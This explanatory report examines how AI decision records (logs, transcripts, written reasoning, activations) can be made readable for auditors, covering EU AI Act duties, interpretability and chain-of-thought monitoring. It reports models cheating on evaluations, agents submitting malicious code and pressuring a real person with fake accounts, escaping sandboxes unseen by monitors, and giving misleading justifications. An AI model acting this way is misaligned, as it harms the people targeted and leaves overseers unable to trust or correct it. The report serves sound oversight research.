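# Making logged AI decisions readable for auditors, and the errors this introduces

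## What AI systems record and who has to check it

AI auditing means checking how an AI system behaves and whether it meets the rules that apply to it. Much of this checking relies on records. A system that screens job applicants or advises on loans usually records something about each case, and a person who later wants to know what, if anything, went wrong starts from that record. Software produces most of these records for engineers or other software, and outsiders can seldom read them without help. A person or another program first has to turn them into a readable account, which can introduce errors.

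An auditor, broadly, is anyone outside the team that built a system who must judge from records how the system behaved. What an auditor can find out depends heavily on which records exist. There are four main kinds of records.

### Four records of one loan decision

A hypothetical bank handles loan applications with an AI agent it bought from a software company. The agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that works through a task in several steps and can operate other software. An applicant asks to borrow €15,000 over five years. The agent reads the form, fetches a credit report, runs the bank's affordability calculator and recommends refusal. A loan officer confirms the recommendation half a minute later.

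The event log is a time-stamped list of what the system did. Here it might show that the form arrived at 10:02:11, that the agent requested the credit report three seconds later, that the calculator returned a figure of 42% and that officer 214 pressed "confirm" at 10:03:02. It would probably also give the model version. An auditor can use the log to establish what happened, in what order, and whether a human signed off, but it doesn't record the reasons for any of these steps.

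A transcript is the full text of the run, including the bank's instructions to the agent, the form, the credit report, the calculator's result and every message the agent wrote. Suppose the bank tells the agent to treat repayments above 40% of income as a warning sign and to weigh them against the rest of the file. An auditor can see that rule in the transcript, and also that the credit report lists a default belonging to somebody else, or that the form gives the applicant's postcode. The transcript shows everything that could have influenced the recommendation, but not which parts did.

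Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. It is part of the transcript if the operator keeps it. In this case, the model might write that repayments would take 42% of income, that the guideline is 40%, and that the applicant has no guarantor, so refusal is the safer course. Of all the records, this one looks most like an explanation of the decision.

The fourth kind, activations, are the lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model splits text into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, and represents each token as a list of typically thousands of numbers. Each list then passes through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer changes the list through arithmetic, partly by mixing in information from the lists of earlier tokens. By the later layers, the list for the last token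 of the form can therefore carry information about the applicant's income, the bank's guideline and much else. After the final layer, the model converts that list into a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the following token.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. The form can affect whether the model writes "refuse" only through these lists. An auditor who could read them could check whether they represented the applicant's postcode, or a guess at their nationality, when the model wrote that word. Nobody can read them by eye, and operators usually discard them, but anyone with the model and the transcript can recompute them almost exactly by running the same text through the same version.

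### Faithful and plausible accounts

The model generates its written reasoning about the 42% the same way it generates all its text, one token at a time, with each token a likely continuation of the text so far. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasoning describes the computation that leads to the refusal, although it may well do so, since the reasoning is also part of the input the model uses to generate its answer.

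An account is faithful if it correctly states what caused the output. It is plausible if it fits the file and the bank's policy, and an experienced loan officer would find nothing odd in it. Suppose an auditor runs the application many times with the original postcode and many times with a different one, changing nothing else. If the agent recommends refusal clearly less often with the new postcode, the postcode influenced the output, and an account that mentioned only the 42% was plausible but unfaithful. A single rerun would not be enough to show this, because software usually picks tokens partly by chance.

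In a real case, the repayment figure and the postcode might both weigh against the applicant while the reasoning names only the first. The reasoning would then be misleading even though every sentence in it was true. A correct explanation may also sound absurd, for instance that the agent refused because the form gave a telephone number in a foreign format, and a reader who judges explanations by how reasonable they sound would reject it. An auditor can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful takes evidence beyond the text, such as an experiment like the one with the postcode or an examination of the activations.

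### Who reads the records, and for what

A regulator checking the bank mostly wants to know about compliance, that is, whether the approved version of the agent ran, for the purpose its maker declared, with a competent person in charge. The regulator can check much of this from an event log. With enough logged cases, the regulator could also compare refusal rates across postcodes and find a suspicious pattern without having to explain any single refusal.

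Evaluators test a model before release and read transcripts of the test runs to find harmful behaviour before it affects anyone. They can usually run the system again with altered inputs. Investigators who arrive after an incident often cannot, because the company may have withdrawn the version that made the mistake. They also cannot choose the case, and they have only the records that somebody happened to keep. Researchers have more freedom to choose their cases, and they are the most likely to work with activations because they want to know how models arrive at outputs in general.

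The applicant, though not an auditor, has the most direct interest in the answer. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, lists credit among the decisions whose reasons people cannot see, and argues that they therefore cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

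Article 12, on record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, and not for other systems such as a loan agent. Those minimum contents are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

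*Article 19*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty under *Article 26*, according to the European Commission's page. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. Banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. Article 26 also requires a bank using a high-risk system to put competent, trained people in charge of oversight and to tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

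Article 14 sets out what those overseers must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists abilities that include understanding the system's capacities and limitations, interpreting its output correctly, overriding that output and stopping the system. Overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. The article is meant for overseers such as the loan officer who confirmed a refusal in half a minute.

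Article 86 is the provision closest to the applicant's own question. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on output from most kinds of Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it. Recital 171, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the AI output, as quoted on Mishcon's *Article 86* page, so a bank has some room to argue that its loan officer made the decision.

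### When the duties apply

Most of this is not yet binding. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postpones the core high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. Their start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the loan agent, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The reasons given in the preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

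Article 86 is in a chapter that the amendments did not postpone, so it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. On paper, the right to an explanation therefore takes effect sixteen months before the duty to keep the logs that an explanation might draw on. It is doubtful how much the right will help people in the meantime. Almost all of Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is postponed. Under the amended Article 111, the Act also binds operators of a high-risk system that reached the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, that exemption covers Article 86 too, so an applicant turned down by an existing agent in December 2026 would have a right that no operator was bound to honour. A court could read the provisions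 differently. Data protection law separately entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions, but the officer's click makes it arguable whether this decision was solely automated.

The same amendments now allow the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, to order companies to retain data and to provide access to their systems and explanations of them. The Office may also appoint outside experts and auditors. These powers cover only systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. There are several exceptions, one of which concerns financial institutions. A bank that uses a loan agent bought from another company would answer to a national supervisor.

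### The logging standards

*Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log under Article 12, so providers have to work it out from their own risk assessment. Two technical standards are supposed to fill this gap, but neither was final when their status was last reported.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. Voting on an earlier draft closed in February 2026, and Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. DIN, the German standards body, gives the standard a 2026 date on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the German version as a final draft. The European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, is further behind. The draft, which the European standards committee CEN titles *AI trustworthiness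 framework*, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. The European standard matters more legally because, once the EU's Official Journal cites the finished version, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. Smith describes the international standard as supplying the technical specification and the European one as fitting it to the Act.

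The drafts give a fair idea of what a compliant log will look like. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the international draft as it stood in December 2025. In that draft, three things trigger logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries cover error codes and their severity, retries and fallbacks, escalations to a person, time stamps and component identifiers. The draft imposes no fixed format. CEN's draft gives similar examples of events, such as changes in inputs, accuracy, computing load, security status or data quality. It also ties the level of traceability to the harm at stake. Where that harm is irreversible, a provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace it to its source, which could take much longer than six months.

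### How far the law requires anyone to understand why

Neither list of events includes the reasons for a decision. In CEN's draft, traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or provider must be able to reconstruct from the logs enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The loan agent could pass that test even on the run in which a postcode changed the outcome, because it was the right version, was used for its intended purpose, and ran without errors.

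Article 14 comes somewhat closer, since an overseer who must interpret an output correctly needs to know more than that it occurred. But interpreting a "refuse" recommendation may only require knowing how reliable such recommendations are and what they leave out. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, and it requires that overseers be enabled to interpret outputs only "as appropriate and proportionate".

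The dispute over Article 86 is about what "meaningful" requires. On a narrow reading, the bank only has to explain its own decision, by saying that the agent recommended refusal, an officer agreed, and the main element was a repayment burden of 42%. The bank would most likely have copied that last part from the agent's written reasoning. If the agent actually based its recommendation on the postcode, the bank has passed on a false explanation in good faith. BEUC, a consumer body, holds that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. By that standard the bank's answer is inadequate, because an applicant who pays off a debt and applies again may be refused for the same undisclosed reason. BEUC's reading fits the purpose of the right better. But Article 86 contains no test of whether an explanation is true of the model, and *The Right to Explanation*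 (2025), an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, finds structural weaknesses in the provision, above all in its enforcement. The AI Office can fine companies that supply it with incorrect information, but the amendments do not define a correct explanation of a model's output either.

Article 86 requires the bank to explain the refusal, but another firm holds much of the evidence. Only the software company, or whichever firm runs the underlying language model, can compute the activations, and it may not pass on all of the written reasoning. The bank may therefore have to explain the refusal from an event log and an incomplete transcript.

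## Why people cannot read the raw records unaided

Suppose the software company gives an auditor everything it has on the refused loan: the event log, the full transcript with its written reasoning, and the activations. The auditor would still have trouble reading it. There may be too much text for one person to read, the activations are unlabelled numbers, and the written reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. The meaning of a line can also depend on something in another file, and the auditor may not know the work well enough to judge it. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others. For example, a summary shortens a transcript but is of little help to a reader who can't tell whether the work it describes was sound.

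### Volume

At three quarters of a word per token, a million tokens is 750,000 words. Reading them once at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, takes about 52 hours, or six and a half working days without breaks or rereading. The actual time is probably longer, because transcripts are full of program code, tables and error messages, which people read more slowly than prose.

A single agent run can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, and evaluators usually review more than one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran five of them 475 times each to measure how often they cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). If the 2,375 transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens, an assumed figure, one person would need about 12,400 hours to read them, or nearly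 seven years of full-time work. AISI reviews transcripts manually and also uses a language model to search for suspicious behaviour.

The loan agent's runs are much shorter. A 10,000-token run takes about half an hour to read, which is manageable for an investigator with one disputed refusal. But a bank that handles fifty applications a day would produce 26 hours of daily reading.

An auditor can read a random sample instead, which works well for common faults. If 5% of runs contain a fault that the reader would recognise on sight, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the fault occurs in one run in a thousand, the auditor would need to read about 3,000 transcripts for the same chance, which would take some 1,560 hours. Rare faults can be the most serious, so auditors have good reason to use a machine to search the rest.

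Some of the records' length is padding. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores written reasoning partly on its length, how often it repeats a step without adding anything, and how often it backtracks. Backtracking is especially awkward for human readers because a model may spend pages on a plan, drop it in half a sentence and continue with another. Someone who skims can easily mistake the abandoned plan for the real one.

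### Form

Activations are a far larger record. A model that produces a list of 8,192 numbers at each of 80 layers computes 655,360 of these numbers for every token, or about 655 billion over a million tokens. Reading one number a second without sleeping, a person would need more than 20,000 years. The harder problem, though, is that nobody knows in advance what to search for. A computer can handle the size, since at two bytes each the numbers take up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and can be searched quickly.

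In conventional software, a programmer decides what each stored number stands for. The bank's affordability calculator has a variable for monthly repayments, and an engineer can say what will happen if it rises. Training sets the values inside a language model by adjusting them until the outputs improve, and nothing in that process requires any one number to have a meaning of its own. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* draws the same contrast and estimates that researchers understand AI less than a thousandth as well as conventional software, though it acknowledges that the fraction was not calculated. The page is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic.

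Many positions in the list respond to several unrelated things. Some roughly track one thing, so that position 3,107, say, is high whenever the text concerns debt. Researchers often call a position in the list a neuron, although the word strictly applies only to positions in certain lists inside each layer. The leading explanation for the mixed responses is superposition: a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern across many neurons. Geometrically, each concept is a direction in the space of possible activations.

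A toy model with two neurons and three concepts illustrates this. Let "debt" be the pair (1, 0), "postcode" the pair (−0.5, 0.87) and "guarantor" the pair (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, the pairs have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. If the first neuron's value is −0.5, the active concept could be postcode or guarantor, and the second neuron's value is needed to tell which. To measure how strongly a concept is present, a researcher multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the results. When only postcode is active, it scores about 1 and the other two score about −0.5.

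The scheme fails when too many concepts are active together. If all three are active, their pairs add up to (0, 0), which is the same activation as when none are. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, which is true of most things a text might be about.

With a list of 8,192 numbers, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√8,192, or 0.011, compared with 0.5 in the toy model. A model that uses such a list can therefore store many more than 8,192 concepts with little interference between any two. The interference accumulates slowly. If a hundred unrelated concepts are active at full strength, their combined effect on the reading for another concept is typically about √100 × 0.011, or 0.11.

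Each number in the record mixes small contributions from many concepts. To detect one concept, an auditor needs the whole list of numbers and the concept's direction, which the record doesn't contain. Researchers have to find the direction by experiment, often using a probe, a simple formula fitted to examples in which the concept is known to be present or absent.

Even a good probe may detect only part of what an auditor is looking for. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a model might have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, and that this is even more likely for harder subjects such as ethics. In the loan case, a probe fitted to texts that state a person's nationality could miss the direction the model uses when it infers nationality from a phone number. The auditor would get a negative result and might wrongly clear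 the agent.

A more ambitious tool, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to find all the directions at once by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says in a recorded conversation, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, that these tools excited most of the field for over a year. He later became fairly pessimistic about the most ambitious version, which assumes that a model contains one true set of concepts and that the right autoencoder will decipher it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects more broadly that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation that is both detailed enough to be accurate and short enough for people to grasp.

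That objection is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. An auditor who asks whether a postcode affected one refusal needs to understand much less of it. But even narrow questions currently take a lot of work to answer, and specialists can spend hours interpreting a map of the computation behind one short prompt.

### Language

Written reasoning avoids the problem of form because it consists of words, but its main purpose is to help the model reach an answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so for hard problems it writes down intermediate results and uses them as input for the next step. Developers improve this ability with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to a rewarded answer. If the reward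 depends only on whether the final answer is correct, training does not directly reward the model for keeping the intermediate text readable.

An early case was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first being shown worked examples of readable reasoning. Its text suffered from "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing", according to a description quoted in Alberto's half-satirical newsletter, *The AI Industry Has a Really Dark Secret*. The newsletter also shows what it describes as a leaked sample of reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, full of symbols and fragments, though one sample is poor evidence of how often this happens.

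Illegible reasoning seems to be common, but how often it occurs varies between models. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, an online discussion, quotes a study that found it frequently in every model it tested that had been rewarded for outcomes, except Anthropic's Claude. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ scored worst. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes that model's system card, Anthropic's published report on its testing, which states that illegible thinking rose somewhat compared with earlier models. Most of the affected text was "dense, repetitive, or feature[d] occasional wrong-language tokens", which a patient reader could probably still follow.

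*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) measured how training affects readability by training versions of a model towards different goals and having a second model, GPT-OSS 20B, score how easy their reasoning was to follow. Training only for correct answers lowered the average score by 2.1 points relative to the starting model, while training only for faithfulness raised it by 1.5. These differences are small, since a version trained for both averaged 94.1, but they show that readability depends partly on what developers choose to reward.

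In that experiment, as in much of this research, the reader was a model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a stricter test than asking for a rating. It cuts off a solution to a maths problem before the answer, hides the problem, and asks a model to predict the answer from the partial reasoning. In one version the reader is a separate model, and in another the model reads its own reasoning. If only the model that wrote the reasoning could predict the answer, it would be using something like a private notation, whereas if neither could, the text would have become less informative.

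Auditors also can't assume that a person could check a passage of a transcript just because an AI reviewer understands it well. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tested BabelTele, a way of rewriting ordinary text with abbreviations, symbols and non-standard expressions. The experimenters scored the text with a standard readability formula, then asked people and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro questions about it. They concluded that BabelTele is no longer natural language in the usual sense for people, although models can still use it to answer questions and recover details. The text was deliberately compressed, so the results don't show that models drift into such a style unprompted.

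Researchers disagree about how worrying odd reasoning is. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it to a shorthand that someone develops over years and nobody else can read. According to the post, OpenAI's o3, an older model, reasoned this way more than recent models do, and economic incentives should keep discouraging it as long as plain English is more efficient. The Sonnet 5 result suggests that the improvement has not been steady.

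In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, says messy, jargon-filled reasoning is a better sign than elegant prose because it suggests that training has not polished the text merely to look good. If Schoen is right, a developer who trains for readability may give auditors text that is easier to read but less informative.

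The reasoning may also be missing. UK AISI tests how hard a maths problem a model can solve with no written working, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts the results among several signs that oversight is weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute's technical report on these tests, found that some of the properties oversight relies on were weakening faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at maths problems may not carry over directly to other work. But a routine loan application would take most officers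 less than 40 minutes, so a model could plausibly settle one without writing any reasoning.

In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) treats the problems of form and language as one, because each translation between words and activations loses information. Mickens concludes that a model's words, however fluent, can always fail to represent its computation. This establishes that a gap is possible, but experiments are needed to measure its size in any given model.

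### Context

A line from a transcript can be clear and still mislead a reader who sees it alone. A loan agent that writes "disregard the default" appears to be ignoring evidence of a bad debt, but it is right if the credit agency had already reported that the default belonged to somebody else. "Income confirmed" looks harmless, but the event log may show that the agent never checked the income.

AISI found a more serious example while investigating an incident in its own tests. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it. In follow-up experiments, described in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that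 the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The attacks did not become less frequent, and the model justified them by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated. A reader who saw only that justification, and not the summary that contradicts it, would probably be reassured, because attacking simulated targets is normal in a security test.

The transcript may not contain all the context an auditor needs. AISI defines cheating as going beyond what a task allows, so looking up an answer online is cheating in one test and ordinary research in another, and an auditor needs the rules to tell which. The model's own text may not explain its actions either. Help Net Security reports that some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the steps AISI flagged, so reviewers had to work out the purpose from the surrounding actions.

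Records are harder to read when several agents work together, because each has its own transcript. Suppose the bank splits the loan work among three agents, so that one reads the form, another checks the credit report and a third writes the recommendation. The second agent notices that the default belongs to somebody else but leaves this out of its message to the third, which then recommends refusal. The third agent's transcript looks faultless, because the refusal follows from what it was told. An auditor can find the mistake only by comparing the second agent's notes with the message it sent.

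Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from a US research institute, describes such failures as a normal part of how agents work. Agents can lose track of important information or miss how one sub-task affects another, even when the overall task appears to succeed. Real groups can be much larger than three. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in the episode that led to a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists communication between agents as a separate thing to oversee, alongside activations, written reasoning and actions.

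Sometimes no single run contains anything wrong. A slight bias against certain postcodes, for example, shows only in the refusal rates across many runs. Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's work on the subject, lists detecting such diffuse patterns as a neglected area of oversight research.

### Expertise

An auditor who has a short, clear and complete account may still be unable to judge it, because auditing an AI system takes knowledge of both AI and the work the system does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) stresses knowledge of AI. It warns that examining advanced systems requires computing power and technical skill, and that looking for their faults may not pay well enough to sustain the people who do it. A regulator that lacks the technical skill can hire engineers.

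Those engineers may know little about lending. A banking supervisor can easily check whether repayments come to 42% of an applicant's income. If the agent has also written a new statistical model of default risk, the supervisor needs to know whether the model's assumptions are reasonable, and won't learn that from a plain-language description. Likewise, someone who can't read code would struggle to see that the Mythos 5 agents' submission was malicious.

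People can sometimes judge an agent's decisions by their results, without understanding how it made them. A lender, for example, can wait to see whether borrowers repay. It cannot check refusals this way, because applicants who never received a loan had no chance to repay it. AISI makes a related point about cheating, which it considers especially dangerous in fields where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research.

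Expertise may also decline as AI takes over the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill to oversee a system through practice, and that the system now gets that practice. An officer who assessed loans by hand for ten years will probably notice an odd refusal, while a successor who has only ever confirmed recommendations has had less chance to learn to recognize one. The article makes an argument rather than reporting measurements, but it identifies a problem that better records would not solve.

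### Concepts that people may not have

Translating activations into words assumes that people have words for what the model represents. This would not hold for any non-human concept, meaning a pattern that a model uses to reach its outputs but that matches no idea people already have. AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, its May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. Taylor's summary lists the extent and impact of non-human concepts among the disagreements that the interviews left unresolved.

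Language models learn mostly from human writing, which is a reason to expect many of their concepts to be familiar to people. UK AISI lists "human-interpretable internal representations" among the features of today's systems that make current oversight methods work, but warns that these features may not last. One reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for results whether or not its concepts resemble human ones.

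Evidence from chess suggests that an AI system can develop useful concepts that people lack, and that people can learn at least some of them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Researchers later extracted concepts from it that were new to people and taught them to chess experts. But teaching an expert a new concept takes time, which a regulator with a backlog of cases may not have.

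Nanda doubts that there is a single true set of concepts, which complicates the dispute. If researchers can divide the same activations into concepts in several equally good ways, some divisions may look more human than others, and there is no single count of non-human concepts.

In practice, the danger is that a wrong translation will sound normal. The loan agent might rely on a pattern that combines the phrasing of the form, the order in which the applicant listed debts and the time of submission. English has no word for this combination, so a tool that must describe it in English might choose "financially unstable", which an auditor would accept as an ordinary reason for refusing credit. Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether tools that read its internal activity become harder to build afterwards.

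## The case for giving auditors the model's full written reasoning

Written reasoning is the only one of the four records that already describes the decision in ordinary words, so one group of researchers would build oversight around it. They argue that a model has to reason in text when a task is hard enough, which makes that text the best available record of how it reached its output. On this view, developers should keep the text readable and give auditors all of it.

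Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and UK AISI, among others. They called models that think in human language a unique opportunity for AI safety, but conceded that anyone reading the reasoning would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last.

A model's written reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful to auditors. A fraud investigator can build a case on emails that leave out half of what the senders were thinking, and an auditor can likewise catch a model's misconduct from reasoning that omits some of what caused it.

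### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

The argument starts from a limit on how many steps a model can compute in sequence before it has to write something down. In a model with 80 layers, each layer uses only the output of the layers below it, for the current token or earlier ones, so a calculation in which every step depends on the one before can run through at most 80 layers. To build on a result from the top layer, the model has to write a token and start again from the bottom with that token as part of its input. Over 1,000 tokens it can carry out a chain of up to 80,000 layer-steps, but the chain has to pass through the text about 1,000 times.

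If a harmful plan takes more steps than the model can manage in one pass, it has to write some of its work out as text. That text may still be unreadable, because the model could in principle encode its intermediate results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore states a separate condition that whenever a misaligned action requires reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in a form that a monitor can read.

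The way models are trained is a second reason for optimism. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a search for reasoning that helps the model reach a rewarded answer. If developers never penalise what the model writes in its reasoning, training gives the model no incentive to disguise it.

Both reasons are strongest for misconduct that takes planning, such as multi-stage sabotage. They are weaker for the loan refusal, because comparing 42% with a 40% guideline takes very little computation, and a postcode can bias a recommendation without the model working through any plan to discriminate.

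### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor may be a person or an AI reviewer, and the property may be misconduct or something harmless, such as whether the agent used a hint. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Under both definitions, monitorability depends on the reader as well as the model, so a better AI reviewer can learn more from the same text.

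OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, using three designs. In an intervention test, the experimenters change one thing that alters the agent's behaviour and see whether the monitor can find evidence of the change in the reasoning. The postcode experiment could serve as an intervention test. A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of several specific theorems. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome test, the monitor tries to predict a property that the experimenters can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its own tests.

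The headline score, g-mean², is usually the share of bad runs that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of clean runs that it passes. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad runs and passes 80% of the clean ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it passes no clean runs.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* takes a simpler approach and measures whether a human could follow the reasoning. This gives a lower bound on monitorability, since an AI reviewer may understand text that people can't. The measure is meant as an early warning and doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful.

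### Reviewers with and without the reasoning

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think helped more when it could see the reasoning. There were exceptions, notably a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

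Overseeing models by their actions alone is becoming less effective. UK AISI tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, and the model's safeguards were switched off for the test. The figure for DERWENT, the code name of a newer model whose developer AISI has not named, was 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

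More text doesn't always help, however. In another AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of runs in which the older GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the reviewer accepted. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

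This result seriously challenges the assumption that a reviewer with more evidence must do better. But it bears more on how auditors should use the reasoning than on whether they should receive it. An auditor could run the reviewer twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and follow up whatever either pass flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

### Raw reasoning and the version users see

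Raw reasoning is the text exactly as the model generated it. Many developers instead show users a shorter version written by a second model. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) give two reasons for withholding the raw text. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

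A summary can be good for users but omit what auditors need. Suppose the loan agent writes 3,000 words of reasoning, almost all of it about income and debts, with one sentence about whether the applicant's postcode suggests a higher risk. A 150-word summary would reasonably cover the income and debts and leave out the postcode, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs to see that sentence.

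There seems to be little systematic evidence of what real summaries omit, but one example comes from the UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos attacked a real software project. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that at one point the summarising model apparently refused to process the reasoning, and instead wrote that it would not rewrite or engage with thinking about deceiving maintainers and evading detection. The readable version therefore lacked the content an investigator would most want. An alert reader would have noticed the refusal and asked for the original, but a bland summary of the same passage would have been easier to miss.

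AISI did analyse raw reasoning when it later investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The investigators also asked the model whether its target was real and whether an attack would be harmful, to compare its answers with what it wrote while working. According to The Indian Express, the model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry on with it. It also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. AISI called this motivated reasoning, and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced errors both ways.

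The raw text can also need translating. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI, in a report on misaligned agents, printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. Publishing both lets readers check the interpretation against the original, which they can't do with a summary alone.

### Which auditors have obtained it

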